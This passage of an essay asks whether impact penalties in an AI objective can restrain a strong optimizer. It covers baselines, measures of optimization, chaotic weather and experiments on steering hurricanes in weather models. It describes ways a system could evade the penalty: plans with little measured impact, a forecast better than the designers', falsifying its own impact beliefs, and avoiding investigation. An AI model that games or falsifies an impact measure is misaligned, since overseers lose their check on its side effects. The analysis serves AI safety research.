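# Can penalizing counterfactual impact restrain a strong optimizer?

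## Impact, optimization and how the two come apart

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's reward based on how much difference the system makes to the world. Researchers proposed it as protection against incomplete goals. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable system may wreck whatever its goal leaves out. If every large change reduces the system's reward, a flawed goal should at worst produce a system that does too little. Naiff and Goel (2023) review this work in *Low-impact agency* and describe the hope that keeping changes small may be a much easier objective to give a machine than the full range of human values.

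Optimization is different from impact. A system optimizes when it steers outcomes into a narrow set and steers them back when something disturbs them. A thermostat steers a room toward 20 degrees even on a day when the room would have stayed at 20 degrees anyway. Dropping a tray of glasses changes the room without steering it toward any particular outcome. A very capable AI system with a bad goal is frightening mostly because of its steering, but an impact penalty penalizes the difference the system makes. Whether the penalty can restrain such a system depends on how closely impact and optimization are related, and in some very simple cases they are not related at all.

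### The vase and the penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. An objective that covers only the box gives everything else in the room a value of zero, so the robot would accept major damage in exchange for a tiny gain in speed. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalizing change to the environment in general.

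Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about risks from advanced AI, gives larger-scale examples in *Low impact*. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact system would fill the cauldron while affecting as little else as possible. If told to paint all cars pink, it would not use self-replicating machines that kept replicating after the last car was pink.

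The usual reason for penalizing change as such, even though many changes are good, is that the world already suits people fairly well, so an arbitrary large change is more likely to hurt than to help. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the world suits people because past human effort has improved it and continuing effort keeps pushing it toward states that people like. They add that human preferences evolved to fit the world, as the need for oxygen fits the air. Their first reference point is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and they call any result below it detrimental. A broken vase is detrimental in this sense but hardly a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues scale the loss against a second reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences. On this account,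 an agent causes a catastrophe when it undoes much of what made the world suit people. The agent they have in mind has no malice and does the damage as a by-product of pursuing a goal that captures human intentions badly, which is the situation an impact penalty is supposed to cover.

Most proposals share one formula, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write in roughly this form:

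total reward = R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world at a given moment, and R(s) is the task reward. The formula compares s with a baseline state b, and d measures the distance between them. The penalty weight λ is the amount subtracted from the task reward for each unit of distance.

The weight λ determines whether the robot spares the vase. Suppose the direct route earns 10 points and the detour 9, and a broken vase counts as one unit of impact. Moving the box adds the same impact on both routes, so it can be ignored. With λ at 5, the direct route nets 5 points and the detour 9, so the robot spares the vase. With λ at 0.5, the direct route nets 9.5, so the robot breaks the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette, which no cook can make without breaking eggs. If the omelette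 earns 20 points and the broken eggs count as one unit, a λ of 5 leaves 15 points and the robot cooks. At a λ of 30, it does better by standing still. This flexibility is the reason for using a penalty rather than a hard rule, since a rule against all irreversible change would forbid the omelette however much the designer wanted it.

Nobody has a general method for choosing λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on agents built from language models, so the formula is still in use.

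The distance d is harder still to define. Naiff and Goel point out that any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so a useful distance has to pick out the changes people care about. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which counts as constant or as constantly changing depending on how the designer describes the room. Some later proposals compare the agent's attainable utility, meaning what it could still achieve from each state, instead of comparing the states directly.

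### What the penalty compares the world with

The literature uses three baselines, which a simple example can distinguish. Someone switches the robot on at 9:00. A colleague drinks a cup of coffee at 9:10, and the robot opens a door at 9:20. At 9:30, the robot is about to push the box.

The starting-state baseline is the room as it was at nine, with the cup full, the door closed and the box in its old place. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since nine, so the cup is empty and the door is closed. The stepwise inaction baseline is the room as it would be if the robot did nothing at this step, given everything it has already done, so the cup is empty and the door is open, but the push has not happened.

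The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the colleague's empty cup, which gives it a reason to stop her from drinking. The inaction baseline removes that reason but keeps penalizing the robot for the open door, and for anything else it has achieved, so the robot has a reason to undo its own work. The stepwise version penalizes each action only once. However, Lindner and colleagues observe that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a system driving a car on a highway.

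The stepwise baseline also needs an addition to catch delayed effects. If the robot sets a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too, so the robot is not penalized. Krakovna and colleagues address this by comparing what would follow if the robot acted now and then stopped with what would follow if it stopped immediately.

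Both inaction baselines depend on a prediction about a world that never happens and on what counts as inaction. Inaction can mean that nobody ever switched the system on, or that the system is running but does nothing. The two readings hardly differ for a robot in an empty room, but they can differ a great deal when other people or machines would react to the system's absence.

### Three ways to measure optimization

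The oldest proposal, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), ranks all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy a goal and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. With eight possible outcomes, the second-best scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good, and the best scores 3. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20. If some outcomes are likelier than others, their probabilities replace the plain count, and Yudkowsky takes those probabilities from a world with no optimization in it.

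Another family of measures compares the world with the system to the world without it. On this view, a system optimizes a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against this definition with two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap would, but it is only a rigid piece of material, not an optimizer. Filan's liver makes his bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be, because he could not live and earn money without it, but we would not call the liver an optimizer of bank balances.

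This with-and-without measure makes the same comparison as an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. The penalty counts changes in every direction and the measure counts only gains for one goal, but both subtract a world in which the system is missing, so both fail wherever that comparison fails. Target size ends up relying on the same comparison if the starting probabilities are defined carelessly. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) interpret these probabilities as beliefs about what happens "if we don't act". This differs from a world with no optimization, because other optimizers may still be at work while "we" do nothing.

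Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks instead at whether a system recovers from disturbance. An optimizing system moves from a wide range of starting points into a small set of end states, and still gets there if disturbed on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer, a little later. Similarly, builders put back a wall that vanished overnight. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one while they are rolling makes the whole set come to rest somewhere else. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint thinks the question about the liver is a mistake. The person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system,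 and there need be no answer to which organ does the optimizing.

### Eight outcomes

A small example shows how these concepts differ. A machine ends each run in one of eight states, numbered 1 to 8. Left alone, it ends in each state with probability 1/8.

If a device randomly knocks the machine in the middle of every run, the final state is a fresh draw. The knock changes the outcome in seven runs out of eight, and in the remaining one the new state happens to match the one that would have occurred anyway. The final states are still spread evenly over all eight numbers, so the knocks narrow the outcomes by log₂(8/8) = 0 bits.

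Now suppose a controller replaces the knocking device. It always brings the machine to state 5 and corrects it whenever something pushes it away. This narrows eight possibilities to one, which is log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. Without the controller, the machine would still reach state 5 in one run out of eight, so the controller, like the knocking device, changes the outcome in the other seven. If the controller has an identical backup that takes over when it is missing, the machine ends in state 5 every time, with or without the original controller.

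| System | Runs that would end differently without it | Narrowing | Returns to 5 after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random knocks | 7 in 8 | 0 bits | no |
| Controller alone | 7 in 8 | 3 bits | yes |
| Controller with identical backup | 0 in 8 | 3 bits | yes |

An impact penalty that compares final states run by run penalizes the random knocks and the lone controller equally, though the controller steers perfectly and the knocks do not steer. It does not penalize the controller with a backup at all. The with-and-without measure necessarily fails when there is a backup too, and Filan makes the same point in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* with a Go player who has a stronger player waiting behind him. Flint's test gives the sensible answer in all three rows because it involves pushing the machine and observing where it goes, without removing anything.

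The 3 bits in the last row depend on the choice of default, which here is a machine with neither controller nor backup. If the default is instead the machine without this particular controller, it includes the backup, so state 5 is certain in advance and the score falls to zero. The bits also describe the spread of results over many runs, whereas Yudkowsky's formula would give 3 bits to a single lucky knock that landed on 5.

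A proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant puts both quantities into one equation. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), present it as follows. Begin with disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes away from their default, whatever the goal. They measure it by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good:

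optimization = the minimum of KL(q ‖ p), over every q whose expected utility is at least that of the system's own distribution

where p is the default distribution and q is any alternative to it. (This covers cases in which the system improves on the default; they treat losses separately.) Suppose that states 5 and 6 would satisfy the goal equally well and that the lone controller still insists on 5. Its disturbance is 3 bits. An even split between 5 and 6 would have been just as good and lies only 2 bits from the default, so the controller gets 2 bits of optimization, and the third bit is wasted motion.

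This is the clearest statement that impact and optimization differ, but it also supports the case for impact penalties. The system's own distribution is one of the candidates for q, so optimization in this sense can never exceed disturbance, and capping disturbance would also cap optimization. The random knocks are no longer a problem, because they leave the probabilities unchanged and so have a disturbance of zero. However, this version requires a default distribution free of other steering, and the presence of a backup violates that requirement.

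The penalty also depends on who makes the forecast. A system that could predict exactly how each knock would end would foresee two definite and usually different results, one with the knock and one without, so the penalty would count the noise again. Lindner and colleagues also conclude that, under impact penalties in general, the better an agent predicts the detailed consequences of its actions, the stronger its incentive to do nothing.

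### Missed steering and punished noise

The table raises two worries about using an impact penalty for safety. The first is that the penalty can miss steering. A defender may answer that a system whose removal changes nothing does no harm of its own. That seems right for assigning blame, but it is weaker as a safety check, because the zero in the last row depends on the controller's surroundings. If the backup broke, the zero would disappear even if the controller stayed the same.

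The other worry is that the penalty also applies to incidental effects. If any movement eventually changes the weather somewhere, nearly every action receives a large penalty, even a harmless one. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, does not help much, because a weight low enough to let the system act also permits real damage.

Both worries grow with the system's ability. A strong optimizer here means a system that searches a very large space of plans, including plans its designers did not imagine. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, compares it to a good chess program playing a beginner. The beginner cannot think of everything the program might do on the board, but is reassured that it can do nothing off the board. Designers have no such reassurance about a strong optimizer acting in the wider world.

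*Unforeseen maximum* gives an example of a designer overlooking a higher-scoring strategy. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expected that a system with the goal of making its sensory data ever more compressible would take up art and science. The system could score far higher by having some object encrypt long streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key, since each key turns a stream that looked random into one with a short description. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an approximation of what its designers want will bring about a catastrophe, unless the designers supply an astronomical number of bits about what they want.

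With an impact penalty, a strong optimizer maximizes task reward minus λ times measured impact, so any effect the measure misses is not penalized. A designer can test the penalty on the plans that come to mind, such as the detour around the vase, but the system will compare those plans with many others. If one of them strongly steers the world while keeping measured impact small, the penalty gives the system no reason to choose a different plan.

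## Cooling a data centre when any action changes the weather

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance grows until the weather all over the world differs from what it would have been (the butterfly effect). A butterfly that flaps its wings today may cause a hurricane on another continent next year, or just as easily prevent one. A machine that switches on a fan disturbs far more air than a butterfly does. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline compares the world where the fan ran with the world where it stayed off, and after a year those two worlds have different weather on almost every day.

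Yudkowsky argues in *Low impact* that this could make an impact penalty worthless. If everything the system does rearranges the atmosphere, the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one arrangement to another. It could cause a hurricane on purpose, or strike a target with lightning, with little extra penalty, since those air molecules were going to move anyway. This failure is called saturation. Nearly every action scores close to the maximum impact, so the penalty no longer ranks actions.

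Some measures saturate even without chaos. Suppose a measure counts how many things in the universe an action affects at all. Twitching a thumb shifts some atoms, and their gravity pulls slightly on atoms at the far side of the galaxy, so every action affects everything and gets the top score. Measuring how far things move, instead of whether they move, solves this problem for the distant atoms but not for the weather, where chaos turns a minute shift into a large one.

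Designers may not foresee this failure. A system of modest ability has a simple model of the world, in which most actions affect only a few things, and a penalty computed from that model works well in tests. Once the system knows enough physics to realize that everything it does affects the weather, the same penalty reaches its maximum whatever the system does. Yudkowsky warns that by then the system may be too capable for anyone to switch off.

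### Two ways to cool a building, one score

Filan turned this argument into two small problems in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list of situations for checking whether a method produces the behaviour people want. In one of them, Chaotic Weather, a system has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or cause a new ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. The ice age and the normal method change the positions and momenta of air molecules by the same amount, but people would want the system to use the normal method.

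An invented example shows why a saturated penalty cannot produce that choice. Normal cooling earns 10 points of task reward, the ice age earns 12, and doing nothing earns 0. The impact measure is the share of air molecules that end up somewhere else, so it cannot exceed 1. Normal cooling and the ice age both score 0.99, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Choice | Task reward | Measured impact | Net reward at λ = 5 | Net reward at λ = 20 |
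|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal cooling | 10 | 0.99 | 5.05 | −9.8 |
| Ice age | 12 | 0.99 | 7.05 | −7.8 |

With λ at 5 the system chooses the ice age, and with λ at 20 it does nothing. No value of λ makes it choose normal cooling, because both ways of cooling lose the same amount to the penalty and the ice age stays 2 points ahead. When λ passes about 12.1, the ice age also falls below zero and doing nothing scores highest.

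The penalty would still fail if the two scores differed slightly. If the ice age scored 0.999, λ would have to exceed 222 for the extra 0.009 of impact to cancel its 2-point lead. But normal cooling has a negative net reward once λ is just over 10, so the system would stop working long before λ reached 222.

### Averaging over regions

Filan suggests ignoring the momentum of individual molecules and measuring the average momentum in each region. Average temperature works the same way. Suppose normal cooling moves regional average temperatures by 0.01 on a scale capped at 1, and the ice age moves them by 0.9. With λ at 5, normal cooling nets 9.95 and the ice age 7.5, so the system chooses normal cooling, as its owners want. It makes the same choice for every λ between about 2.25 and 1,000, so even a designer with no good method for choosing λ would very likely pick a value that works.

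Naiff and Goel describe a much larger version, with billions of features such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list should be coarse enough that a harmless action leaves the features unchanged, but detailed enough that the system could do nothing drastic without changing some of them.

Yudkowsky objected to an early proposal of this kind in 2012 because butterfly effects also reach the coarse features. If the weather changes, so does the air pressure in Dhaka. A system that has to keep every feature on the path it would have followed without the system must therefore counteract the effects of its own existence. Yudkowsky expected such a system to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale, and thought that weighting the features differently would not remove the incentive. *Low impact* gives a more modest example, in which a system that has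 to paint cars also sets up a weather-control network so that its later actions will no longer disturb the weather.

The incentive to control the weather grows with the penalty weight λ. Suppose normal cooling earns 10 points of task reward, and a weather-control network reduces that reward by 1 point but cuts the measured impact of cooling from 0.01 to 0.001. With λ at 5, the network reduces the penalty by less than 0.05 points, so the system does not build it. With λ at 500, the system scores 5 points after the penalty without the network and 8.5 with it. A cautious designer who sets λ high would therefore get a machine that takes control of the weather, and an impact measure based on regional temperatures would score this as an improvement.

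The designer could add features that register large construction projects, and then the system would no longer benefit from building this network. But this fix only covers the kinds of machinery that somebody thought to list. A more general fix is not to penalize the system for disturbances it cannot foresee, because then it gains nothing by cancelling them.

### Comparing forecasts instead of histories

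Filan's other problem, Chaotic Hurricanes, shows why averages alone are not enough. The system again has to cool a data centre, and anything it does creates some hurricanes and prevents others, leaving the total roughly the same. Normal cooling happens to send hurricanes to uninhabited land of little economic value. The system could instead engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes to stop them from emitting the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. Counting hurricanes worldwide cannot distinguish these options. Counting them by region cannot either if the measure compares one actual future with one alternative, because normal cooling also moves hurricanes between regions.

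The measured impact of cooling the data centre depends on whether the penalty compares single histories or forecasts. Suppose one hurricane will hit one of 100 equal stretches of coast next year, and no one can predict which. If the system cools normally, the hurricane lands on a different stretch than it otherwise would in about 99 cases out of 100, so comparing single histories gives an impact of 0.99. But the forecast is 1% for each stretch whether or not the system acts, so comparing forecasts gives an impact of 0.

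Now suppose the system finds a way to send the hurricane to a particular industrial port with 90% probability. The port's risk rises from 1% to 90%, and the risk everywhere else falls to make up the difference. A common measure of the gap between two forecasts is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, which here is 0.89. If normal cooling again earns 10 points and aiming the hurricane earns 12, then with λ at 5 normal cooling keeps all 10 points and aiming the hurricane scores 12 − 5 × 0.89 = 7.55.

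The system must forecast each world separately and then compare the forecasts. If it forecasts the difference between the worlds directly, it will correctly predict that the hurricane will land somewhere else, and the impact will return to 0.99.

Comparing forecasts also requires some averaging over detail. Suppose the two forecasts assign probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, down to the last atom. The system acted in every description in one forecast and in none in the other, so the forecasts have no outcome in common and the distance between them is at its maximum. The measure therefore has to treat worlds that differ only in such details as the same outcome.

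Naiff and Goel also favour counting predictable effects because people who talk about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that someone could have predicted to some extent. Nobody holds people responsible for changing the future of the world by lifting a finger, even though doing so can, through the weather, delay a conception by seconds and lead to the birth of a child with a different genetic makeup.

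Yudkowsky is uneasy about this repair because it makes impact depend on what the system knows. He asks whether a system would be allowed to release poison into the environment as long as it does not know who will get hurt.

The answer depends on how the measure adds up effects. Suppose a factory's waste will kill one person in a town of 1,000, but nobody can predict who. Each resident's risk of death rises by 0.1 percentage points, so a measure calculated separately for each resident that leaves out small changes would be zero. A measure based on the total number of deaths would include the one certain death. The polluter can foresee that death without knowing who will die, so a penalty based on a forecast of the whole outcome would apply. It would not apply to a polluter who had never found out that the waste was poisonous. A penalty on foreseen effects can therefore give a system a reason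 not to investigate, since it might discover effects that it would then be penalized for.

### Can the measure do without human values?

Impact penalties were appealing partly because nobody would have to tell the machine what people care about. Filan raised a difficulty with this on his podcast, AXRP, when he spoke to Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability. A butterfly that changes all of next year's weather presumably shouldn't count as causing a side effect, but someone who deliberately sends a hurricane to an important city should. Filan asked how the two differ, except that people care more about the hurricane.

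Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. She mentioned an example by Stuart Armstrong, who did some of the earliest work on low-impact AI. A robot crossing a room knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, perhaps nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the spill matters. The robot can't tell which case it is in from the physical change alone.

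Naiff and Goel report an argument against trying to find the important features automatically by looking only at big objects such as mountains and planets. Suppose a system calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. A measure that treats the planets as important and people as negligible is obviously useless, but seeing what is wrong with it requires human values.

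Comparing forecasts does some of the work without any values. It separates the aimed hurricane from the incidental ones, and it does so without knowing that cities matter. It cannot separate a hurricane aimed at a city from one aimed at an empty stretch of coast, since both score 0.89. For safety this is a tolerable mistake, because the penalty merely forbids something harmless. But the choice to forecast hurricanes by stretch of coast, rather than the positions of molecules or the orbits of planets, already came from someone who knew what people care about. (Measures of attainable utility try to get round chaos by asking what the agent could still achieve, and their designer has to choose which achievements to include.)

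Krakovna does not think it matters very much whether the impact measure is free of values. Human preferences can enter through the features it uses or through the weights on the options it protects. She raises the objection that a designer who has to teach the machine human preferences anyway might as well teach it all of them and drop the measure. She is not certain of the answer, but one advantage she sees in keeping the measure is that people could understand the reward function better if one part of it explicitly stood for low impact.

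The objection seems weaker for weather than for buckets. A designer does not need a full theory of human values to know that regional temperatures and storm damage belong on the list. The list may still have gaps, and a strong optimizer could find them.

### Steering through chaos

Chaos may also protect people from a strong optimizer, since a system can use the weather as a tool only if it can predict the effects of its actions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos limits prediction in ways no amount of intelligence can overcome. It disputes stories in which an AI confined to a box says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a long chain of events that ends in factories that can kill everyone. Such a chain includes a chaotic process somewhere, and from that point on a small error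 about the present ruins the forecast, however clever the planner.

AI Impacts puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days. Beyond that, a forecaster can give averages from past years but cannot predict the weather on a particular day. Similarly, nobody can predict where a pinball will go after a few bounces. An AI could still beat a human player by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

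The pinball example shows that control can succeed where long-range prediction fails. A controller needs only a rough prediction of what a push will do in the near future, as long as it can measure the result and push again. AI Impacts considers the weather partly controllable in this way, by someone who adjusts the inputs every day as new uncertainties grow.

Force alone would not be enough. A fully developed hurricane releases as much heat every 20 minutes as a 10-megaton nuclear bomb, according to Fortune (2024). Anyone who wanted to move one would have to find a place where the atmosphere amplifies a small push. (A close election can amplify a single vote in much the same way.)

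This works in very simple models. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength*, stabilized two of Edward Lorenz's models of the atmosphere, each with only three variables. Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, put the energy required below 0.03% of the system's total in typical runs of one model, and below 2% for most of the simulation in the other. They propose to protect people from real storms, freezes and floods in the same way, with small nudges that a forecasting system monitors and corrects.

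#### Turning Fiona into Sandy

The most striking evidence about realistic weather comes from a search for extreme storms that have never happened. Hurricane Sandy took an unusual turn to the west in 2012 and devastated the coast around New Jersey. Hurricane Fiona took a more ordinary path north over the Atlantic in 2022 and reached land in Nova Scotia. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes to the weather of 22 September 2022 that would have sent Fiona where Sandy went. They wanted examples of plausible disasters for emergency planners and insurers, and were not trying to control the weather.

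They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines conventional equations of motion with corrections learned from past weather. Because a computer can differentiate the whole model, it can work backwards from a forecast and calculate how each part of the starting state should change to bring the forecast closer to a target. The search made 1,000 rounds of such adjustments, each time reducing a quantity of roughly this form:

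loss = (forecast − target)² + α · (average squared change to the starting state) + a term that suppresses short-lived noise

The target was extremely low pressure 48 hours after the start, near where Sandy came ashore. The weight α kept the changes to the starting state small.

In the unaltered forecast, Fiona went to Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa); lower pressure means a stronger storm. In the altered forecast, it followed nearly the same path for a day and a half, then turned sharply west towards the American coast, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's minimum of 940. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, above all to a trough in the jet stream that later merged with it. With changes to the hurricane alone, the storm still went north.

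Hakim and Agrawal then tried 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, with about the same average size as those the search had found. None came remotely close to matching the storm's position or strength. The comparison resembles the one between random knocks and a controller, except that here both kinds of push are small and chaos amplifies them. A penalty on the size of the push would be about the same for the random changes as for the chosen ones.

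The weight α penalizes the size of the system's actions. Without this penalty, the search produced a storm of 896 hPa. The storm still reached about 940 hPa, as strong as Sandy, with α at five times its standard value, and 950 hPa with α at ten times. A designer who limited the size of a system's actions in the hope of limiting their effects would have needed a very high weight to prevent the disaster.

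The same settings also turned four hurricanes besides Fiona (Lee, Humberto, Maria and Gonzalo) into storms stronger than Sandy. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered Fiona forecast in two higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, the storm's pressure fell to 927 and 929 hPa in almost the same place.

The researchers acknowledge a major weakness. The version of the model that ran the search has grid points 2.8 degrees apart, around 300 kilometres at the equator, so it cannot represent the core of a hurricane, and they do not know how this affects the result. The jet stream may seem important mostly because the grid is so coarse. The forecasts also do not show how probable such a storm is. The trough in the altered forecast was about as cold as any that weather balloons over Virginia have recorded at that time of year, so the starting state may be rare.

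A further limitation is more important for deliberate steering: the search changed the starting weather over the whole globe at once, with exact knowledge of its state. No machine could do this to the real atmosphere. The result makes it plausible that small changes to the starting weather can produce very different storms, and that a search can find those changes, but it leaves open whether anything could physically make them.

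#### Pushing in one place

*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, 2026) tested something closer to a physical push. The experiments used Aurora, a weather model that learned entirely from data, and changed the air once, only at chosen sites, a week before the end of the forecast. One experiment imitated cloud seeding by heating and drying the air at three sites in the Caribbean where neighbouring parcels of air drift apart fastest. This moved the simulated Hurricane Sandy by 361 kilometres after seven days. The same treatment at randomly chosen sites moved it by 98 kilometres on average. Seeding three sites in the Pacific, nearly 9,000 kilometres from the storm, moved it by 579 kilometres.

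Nearly all of the Caribbean shift came at the end. After five days Sandy was only about 36 kilometres off its original path, but the gap grew tenfold in the next two days. Sandy had reached a region where a small difference in position decided whether a trough would turn it towards New Jersey or it would head out to sea.

The pushes were small compared with a hurricane but far beyond what anyone can do. The seeding warmed the lowest layer of air by an average of 21 degrees over circles 300 kilometres in radius. Seeding at close to real-world efficiency moved Sandy by 9 kilometres. Aurora does not enforce physical conservation laws, and its training data included Sandy. Huang therefore presents the work as a sensitivity study, not a practical method. Repeated small pushes might have the same effect as one large push, but Huang did not test this.

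A weaker push also has a less predictable outcome because it needs more days to grow, as the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel explains in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*. One of the altered paths kept Sandy away from New Jersey but took it dangerously close to Nantucket. After a certain point, small interventions can no longer change the outcome, Tomoo Yokoyama notes in AIP's *Filtering weather dynamics to find locations of change* (2026). The article covers a method by Yokoyama and Yusuke Imoto that identifies the moments when a storm's path is most sensitive, which they tried on a storm that passed Japan in 2020.

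Nobody has steered a real hurricane. Project Stormfury, a twentieth-century American programme, tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds, but its few experiments were inconclusive. A strong optimizer would face the same limits on measuring the air and on available energy, but it could search many more plans and adjust its plan every day. The evidence undermines the idea that chaos makes aiming a hurricane impossible in principle, though it does not show that such a system could do it.

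### Whose forecast sets the penalty

If a system aims a hurricane at a port, it predicts that the hurricane will arrive there, so an impact penalty based on the system's own forecast will penalize it. In Yudkowsky's argument, deliberate and accidental hurricanes are equal disturbances of the air, but an accidental one need not appear in that forecast.

The penalty disappears if the designers compute it with a worse forecast than the optimizer's. Suppose they use an older weather model, perhaps because they understand and trust it. The optimizer correctly predicts a 90% chance that its plan will bring the hurricane to the port. The older model gives the port a 1% chance with or without the plan, so the measured impact is 0. The plan keeps all 12 points and beats normal cooling, and raising λ changes nothing because it multiplies zero. A wide search would tend to find plans like this.

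Splitting the job into small pushes does little to help the system avoid the penalty. Suppose four pushes on successive days raise the port's risk from 1% to 25%, then to 50%, 75% and 95%. The changes are 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, which add up to 0.94, the same penalty as for a single push. The risk would also drift between pushes as the weather changes, but if the forecasts are sound, the drift averages out and the total penalty is still at least 0.94 on average. However, a measure that ignored every change smaller than 0.3 would not penalize any of the four pushes.

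The natural solution is to compute the penalty from the optimizer's own model of the world. Naiff and Goel assume that any real system would have to do this, since nobody knows the true laws of the universe. They warn that a system that calculates its own impact has an incentive to change its beliefs so that its plans seem harmless. They compare this to a system that tampers with its own reward signal, and they think the incentive may be stronger here, because a system with a falsified impact estimate can still pursue its goals in the real world. They found very little research on the problem.

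Designers could instead weaken the optimizer's forecasts until they are only as accurate as those used to calculate the penalty. The optimizer then couldn't deliberately direct a storm it can't foresee, but it also couldn't warn anyone about one. Good predictions are a large part of a powerful system's value for most tasks people would want it to do.

Even with a perfect match between the two forecasts, normal cooling scored 0 only because nobody could tell where the hurricane would land. If the system could predict that, the penalty would count the incidental change again, as it would for random knocks that a system could predict exactly.

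The ten-day limit keeps this problem small for a data centre. Its waste heat affects the weather so weakly that it would normally take much longer than ten days to change where a hurricane goes, and no forecast can trace an effect that far ahead. Someone who wants to steer a hurricane into a port has to act while the result is still foreseeable, or keep making corrections until it is. So for the weather, incidental and deliberate effects may differ in how foreseeable they are, and a penalty that uses good forecasts could distinguish them.

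The gap narrows for larger projects. A system that manages a continent's power stations and reservoirs might well predict, a week ahead, that its ordinary work will shift a storm. The penalty would then be the same whether the storm moved from a city to the open sea or from the open sea to a city, unless the designer had specified which change people would mind.

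## Making breakfast for the voter who decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. They do not count the breakfast as high impact, because all sorts of minor effects could have swung an election that close.

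That seems reasonable for one breakfast, but less so if the AI knows how the voter will react or cooks for the deciding voter in twenty elections.

### The world in which the AI never started

Armstrong and Levinstein use the usual formula, task reward minus λR, where R is the measured impact. They cap the task reward and choose a task on which the AI can get close to the cap fairly easily. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) described an AI that gains from each paperclip up to the thousandth and from none after that. Such an AI has almost nothing to gain by taking over the world's factories.

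The baseline is the world in which the AI never successfully starts. Armstrong and Levinstein make that world a real possibility by sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI makes one forecast assuming the signal arrived and another assuming the gas blocked it, and R measures the difference between them. People whose AI failed to start would probably switch it on again, so the AI would have to leave those later attempts out of its forecast. News that an AI was running would itself change the world, so Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box to hide whether it is running, though they do not rely on the box to contain it.

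The best known of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures uses the long list of coarse features described earlier, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Two possible worlds count as the same if every feature has the same value in both. R is the largest change in the probability of any one combination of values:

R = the maximum, over all combinations v, of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

The designer has to leave out features tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use. The AI only has to forecast the features, so nobody needs to measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI already in control of the world could set every feature to any value. They hope that it could not gain that control without disturbing some of the features along the way.

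Another of their measures relies on detection. If a nineteenth-century Londoner left no trace that anyone could find today, that person probably had very little impact. Similarly, suppose an ideal reasoner receives randomly chosen facts about the world fifty years after the start date and has to work out whether the AI ever ran. An AI that reshaped the world would give itself away after a few facts, while one that changed little would take far more. Armstrong and Levinstein draw the line where the facts are ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. (Their formula sets R equal to the share of facts needed, which would penalize the AI that is hardest to detect, so a working version has to reverse the scale.)

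### What the cook can foresee

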